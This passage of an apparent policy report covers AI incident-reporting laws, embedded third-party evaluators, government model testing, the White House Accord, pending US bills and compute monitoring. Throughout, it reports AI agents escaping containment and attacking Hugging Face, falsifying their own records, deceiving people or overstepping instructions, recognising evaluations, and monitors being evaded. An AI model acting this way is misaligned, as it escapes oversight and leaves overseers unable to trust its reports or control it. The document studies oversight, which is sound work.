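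KQED notes that when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta made its disclosures later, so other developers' earlier silence was poor evidence that they had had no incidents.

### Legal duties to report

Laws can require companies to report what they would rather keep quiet. This table compares four reporting duties as they stood in early December 2026.

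| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Similar to California's after amendments |
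| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publicity | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | Closed to records requests; yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office |
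| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In practice December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| First known use | OpenAI's report on the German wiki | None yet | None | None yet |

The Digital Omnibus delayed Article 73 in practice by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins had expected the guidance on Article 73 to apply from August 2026. Freshfields points out that the guidance excludes general-purpose models because Article 55 covers them separately.

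California's law did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion may be narrower than that. The law's clause on deception exempts evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, and some of the agents then falsified parts of their own records. The state could still have found that the falsification did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough to count. This ambiguity is a good reason to reword the clause. OpenAI opposed a stricter bill in 2024 but has since called for strengthening SB 53. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the attack.

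Even when SB 53 applies, the public may learn little. A report must give the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The state can share reports with lawmakers and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may first remove what companies describe as trade secrets. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

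Europe's first known case exposed different gaps. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that the wiki takeover fits neither category well, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it on 5 September.

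Article 55 also applies only once a developer has put a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so a regulator could argue that the duty covers at least some of what happened.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included a section on investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. After the wiki case, the company said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks.

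A short reporting deadline helps only if it starts running early enough. If a law had required OpenAI to report the agents' takeover of its server, counting from its discovery by responders on 5 July, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July. A five-day limit would have required one by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 20 July, when OpenAI was already linking the two incidents. Earlier reporting would have protected Hugging Face only if the recipient could read the report, recognise the danger and warn others within a day or so, which none of the three laws guarantees.

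### How far the aviation comparison goes

Aviation is a common model for AI incident reporting. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, funds a confidential reporting system run by the space agency NASA. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing their reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

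A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can demand records, take custody of wreckage and publish its findings. Because it does not write or enforce the rules, it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. The board writes its own conclusions, though manufacturers supply experts to help with the investigation.

The comparison holds where different organisations make the same mistakes. OpenAI and AISI both found that tasks that were impossible, or that agents believed were impossible, contributed to their incidents. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. OpenAI's agents had been struggling with impossible tasks since at least 8 May, and AISI's incident began on 25 July. A confidential report from the team that saw the problem in May might have prompted others to check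 their own tests.

An AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could have chosen its own dates, demanded the May records and asked why the June run continued. At present, investigators must be invited, and there are very few of them, whereas the NTSB has about 400 staff. Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents as well.

Confidential reporting would work less well for AI than for aviation because there are so few frontier developers. A pilot's report could come from any of thousands of crews, but a report about an unreleased model attacking another company would identify its source almost immediately, even with every name removed. Legal protection for the person who reports would therefore matter more than anonymity. The EU has taken a small step towards protecting companies. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of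 wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Air accidents are also hard to miss. Pilots usually know when they have had a narrow escape, and they have a personal interest in preventing the next one. Anthropic did not know about its own intrusions for months, so a duty to report would have achieved nothing until someone looked for them. Reporting rules for AI therefore need to come with a duty to monitor.

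Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident can rerun the model from the same point thousands of times, changing one detail each time to see what made the difference. Anthropic is using this method on its own incidents, but an outside investigator can use it only if the developer preserves the model and the test environment and is required to hand them over.

The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, which is tolerable because the same type of aircraft will still be flying. AI developers replace their models within months, so an AI investigator would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks, as METR did, and correct them as more evidence arrived.

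## Outside auditors and government testing

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it. Nearly every outside check on a frontier developer depends on this kind of permission. The company picks the assessor, decides what the assessor may see and often has a say in what the assessor publishes. In the autumn of 2026 several companies promised assessors much deeper access, and six signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors. No federal law in the United States yet requires such access or audits.

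### What an assessor needs

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third-party evaluators have mostly tested models before release, through similar external connections. But much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a test tied to a release would not have covered it.

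| Access to | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models, with their raw chain of thought | What the developer's most capable agents can do, and how they behave |
| Earlier saved versions and training data | When a behaviour began, and what may have rewarded it |
| Transcripts and monitoring records | What agents did in real work, and which alerts staff dismissed |
| Staff | Why people made the decisions they did, and where else to look |
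| Computing | Whether a rare behaviour reappears over thousands of runs |

Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. For example, a team with nobody who understands reinforcement learning could not judge whether a scoring program had taught a model to cheat.

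The assessor must also be free to report what it finds and have no incentive to withhold it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this standard. Its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million from donors and other funders in six months, so it can do without fees from developers. But METR uses access and computing that AI companies provide, and a company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw them.

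Deeper access makes an assessor a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. An assessor that held a copy of an unreleased model would have far more to lose. GovAI therefore favours "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators work on the developer's own systems under the developer's security. This protects the model well, but the company being assessed then controls the building, the computers and the accounts.

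There is no agreed minimum level of access for outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to a wide range of non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which facts to disclose, and published its findings on all four in May 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it did not have to wait for a new model release.

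METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, the report says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

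The companies' monitors had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic got past existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that evading monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, because a monitor reading their reasoning would have detected the planning. Monitors will be less able to detect such planning if models' reasoning becomes less readable, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since found that this is happening. In October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

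METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. Less than two months after METR's report came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack grew out of a hacking test, so it was not quite the event METR had in mind, but hundreds of agents cooperated without their developer's knowledge.

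The terms of the pilot limit what readers can infer from it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left silently before approving the use of its information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and withdrawn. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.

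METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected what it wrote. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but those comparisons would have helped customers decide which company to trust and regulators decide which to inspect first.

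In October METR followed the pilot with a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, and with terms for its own assessments. The terms allow METR to reveal whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers no longer have to guess whether something important is missing, so this modest change removes one of the pilot's main weaknesses.

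### How access changed at Anthropic

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, about two weeks apart and on very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they describe the changes they made after its comments as minor. But readers have to take this on trust, since a vetoed review would never have appeared.

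For the second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement is good evidence that METR was free to disagree. It does not prove that deeper access led to the finding, because the two reviews covered different sections of the report.

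By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

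### Apollo's team inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
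2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim shows why the team needs computing power as well as office space. Six people working full-time for four months could read about 16,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions in five months. Apollo will therefore have to rely on automated searches, and on monitoring records that may have missed the behaviour Apollo is looking for.

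Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can say so.

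The attestation rule protects against publishing office gossip as fact, but it gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere, such as an engineer's account of why a team ignored a warning.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run but cannot choose to examine a different one. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

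| Assessment | What the assessor received | The company's say over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Could leave silently or withhold its own information, but not veto the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| METR, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
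| Apollo, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and access to researchers | May ask to redact confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements and calls the partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise to host evaluators with the same access as employees. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. GovAI's recommendations are a more neutral point of comparison. They include continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Two reports in four months would be frequent enough, but the pilot has an end date, and a developer could change its training or monitoring soon after Apollo leaves.

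### Can an embedded assessor stay independent?

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become friends with them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University whom Krywko also interviewed, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". She expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, whatever the contract allows.

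Rotating the evaluators would reduce the first problem, but they would leave just as they were becoming familiar with the work. Redactions are easier to deal with. A second outside body could read the full text and state publicly whether each redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Independence also depends on the developer's staff feeling able to speak to an assessor. A company needs to stop staff from carelessly passing on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator, but an employee who is unsure what they may share will tend to say less. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November let assessors talk to its researchers and engineers. Those conversations will be much more useful if OpenAI sets out in writing what staff may tell an assessor and promises not to punish anyone who follows the rules.

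### Public tests and the models that recognise them

Outside groups can make some measurements without special permission. For example, they can run the same tasks on several released models and publish the results. This gives customers the kind of comparison that METR deliberately left out of its report on the four companies.

A single score can be misleading. Suppose a tester measures how often models cheat, running each model the same number of times in each of 20 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 5%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 20 in every scenario. The first model's developer might fix its single fault in a week, but the second model is unreliable in every scenario. Developers may also train their models on tasks like those in a public ranking, which would raise the models' scores more than it improved their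 behaviour.

Models can also behave better because they recognise a test. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but also mentioned being tested significantly more often, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. In one case, its reasoning included a greeting to any evaluators who might be reading. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage work, so Apollo could no longer use those tests to measure the limits of that ability.

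Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, varied the apparent identity of the user while keeping the tasks the same, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Embedded evaluators could run into this problem if they test a model through staff accounts. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models does not.

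Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access partly for this reason. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behavior when it does not suspect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use do not help people anticipate new problems. Real transcripts can show whether good test results carry over to everyday work, but only a test can put a model in a situation that has not happened yet.

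### What government institutes can and cannot do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, studies safeguards and publishes much of its work, including the cybersecurity tests in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI is not a regulator, so it relies on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models and cannot order a company to hand one over, fix a fault or delay a launch.

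The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write voluntary standards. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model with published weights, and in 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way.

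Public institutes have advantages over private assessors. Developers do not pay them, and their staff can work with classified information about weapons or hacking that a non-profit would never see. But a government that wants good relations with AI companies, or wants to promote its own country's products, can influence what its institute studies and publishes.

Assessors generally need a provider's invitation to test a model, and the EU has the clearest existing exception. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the provider to give access and fine a provider that refuses. The Act does not supply the Commission with enough people who know how to do these evaluations, though METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

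### Access before release in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes a consultant who said Trump put off signing that version after objections from industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described the final order as an important step.

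Thirty days is a short time for testing. METR's exercises against monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each took three weeks, and a test of that length would leave nine days to fix any problems and test again. The framework would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

Officials and companies settled on a version of the framework at the White House in August. The government did not publish it, and smaller developers were unhappy about that, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

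The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. About ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers know about both cases and may feel they have little choice about offering their next models for testing.

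If this arrangement is licensing, it lacks the features that usually make licensing acceptable. A company applying for a drug licence can read the criteria, see what evidence it must supply and appeal against a refusal. Under an unpublished framework, a developer cannot prepare properly, and the public cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because they favoured its maker. Supporters can reply that the arrangement let the government act within weeks, and that publishing every test might help people misuse the models.

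### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of Elon Musk's xAI.

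| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from accessing other systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
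| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates apply more to appointments than to results. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to be appointed a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. For the board committee, the companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

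The accord creates no legal duties. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord's supporters prefer cooperation to regulation, as the vice president argued at the signing, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A voluntary agreement can also start much sooner than a law. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access, and OpenAI presented its four assessments as part of meeting its commitments. These statements are weaker evidence of the accord's effect than they seem, because the chief executives of both companies had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing. The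 accord may make more difference at the companies that had not made that promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most detailed criticism. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore hire a demanding assessor and another a lenient one, and both would have met their commitments. An assessor could even review controls it had helped design. Desai wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, publish their methods and undergo independent quality checks.

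Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain if companies had to buy them. The argument about conflicts of interest is still sound. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, and is now one of Anthropic's evaluators. The partnership does not mean Accenture's assessments will be biased, but readers of a report should know about such relationships.

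Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to audit these risks. Financial auditors verify standardised claims made by companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies make no such claims about loss of control, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned to pass that test in training. Cotra thinks outside assessors have valuable work to do, but that companies should first publish the evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

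This objection applies more to some parts of the accord than to others. An auditor can already check whether monitoring runs on every channel, whether staff respond to alerts on time and whether a stop button works. Those checks would have caught several of the failures of 2026, including the biological filters that did not cover Anthropic's contractors. It is much harder to check whether a model has hidden aims, and a clean audit of monitoring and controls should not reassure anybody that it has none.

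### Three bills before Congress

The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the campaign group Secure AI Now cites METR's findings and calls on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory now. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, in the same week as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

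| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to block | Can block dangerous models | Must approve an advanced model before release | Can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Not a main provision | Not a main provision | Yes |
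| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | | Developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions |

All three would change the assessor's position by preventing companies from silently withdrawing from a government evaluation or choosing a more agreeable evaluator. They would not override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act differ in who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer has to win approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could block a release, but the release would go ahead unless the regulator found a problem in time. That makes the quality of its evidence especially important, and it would have to decide without binding federal safety standards to compare a model against.

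The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access. Resident evaluators could see models that a developer never plans to release, and their salaries would not depend on the company. They could still grow too friendly with its staff, as Edwards warns about private assessors. The government would also have to recruit them from the few people with the right experience, for whom METR, Apollo and the AI companies already compete.

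None of the proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, assessors in the United States would still mostly need an invitation.

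## Chips, data centres and agreements between states

An assessor can examine only the projects it knows about, and a government can't count on a rival state to let assessors in. Outsiders can also monitor AI development by tracking computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the chips run for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Someone who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they run can estimate, without seeing any code, the largest training run the developer could have carried out.

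### Estimating a training run from outside

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of capacity in use × time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. The training uses 40% of that capacity and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

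100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

An inspector can also use electricity records to estimate how many chips a site holds and how much computation they could have done. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW), so this cluster would draw about 100 MW, as much as roughly 80,000 American homes. If the inspector had only electricity records showing 100 MW for 90 days, they could infer that the site held at most about 100,000 H100s. Those chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ if 30 to 50% of their capacity was in use.

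If the developer had declared a training run of 10²⁵ operations, that would explain only about 3% of the likely total. The developer might have used the rest legitimately, since the same chips can also run models for customers, but the inspector would know to ask about it. The inspector would also need to know the type of chip. If the site used newer chips that did twice as much work per watt, the true total would be twice the estimate.

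Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations: 10²⁴ in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. This table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach those limits, using the same chips at 40% of capacity.

| Chips | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
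|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

If the limit on training were 10²⁷ operations, inspectors could ignore small sites, because a model that took eight years to train there would be obsolete before it was finished. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would mean they had to find every cluster of 1,000 chips.

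### Six instruments

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared site | Chips that never entered the registry | On paper |
| Location check | A chip that is not where its owner says | What the chip is computing | In use at some cloud companies; close to becoming US law |
| Customer identification | Who is renting the chips | Owners who use their own chips | Effectively required by a US rule for some data centres |
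| Workload report | Large training runs that developers declare | Runs they hide | In EU law |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Data centres above about 10 MW | Most smaller sites | Researchers use satellites; no treaty requires either |
| Attestation device | What a known chip has run | Chips nobody has declared | In research, with some parts on sale |

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible because few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry.

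Chips already sold would be harder to register. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for ten clusters like the one in the example, although nothing suggests they are all in one place. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records could probably do better.

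**Location checks** rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most 150 × t km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km, which rules out mainland China. If it takes 40 milliseconds, it could be up to 6,000 km away, or it could be nearby on a slow network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing chip.

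Nvidia has begun to require something similar of "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that they have had to use its free Fleet Intelligence software since 30 November. The software uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide total, though the new requirement should increase the share. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

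Congress is close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Under the November draft, the check could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip. These would provide very different levels of assurance, and a statement would depend on the company's reliability.

The US chip industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Less than three weeks later, it decided to require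 Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for checks that run as ordinary software.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China, and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. It was not yet law as of 9 December.

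**Customer identification.** A company that can't buy chips can rent them in another country without any chip leaving its permitted location. To detect this, the data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. In November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule requiring data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing remotely to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

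The rule took effect on 19 November. In practice it forces data centres to identify large customers, because they can't otherwise know whether they need a licence. The data centres don't have to find out what those customers are computing, and a customer might hide its real owner. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements include customer checks by cloud companies, perhaps because most of the others rely on inspectors to monitor the chips directly.

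In a workload report, a developer declares what it is training and how much computing power it is using. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

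The run in the example would have exceeded both thresholds. A developer that wants to conceal a run will not report it accurately, so reports need checking against other evidence. They are still useful to an inspector, who can compare the declared total with the number of chips and the electricity they used.

**Satellite and power monitoring.** Satellites can find undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips may cover only about 2,000 square metres but typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with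 one stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

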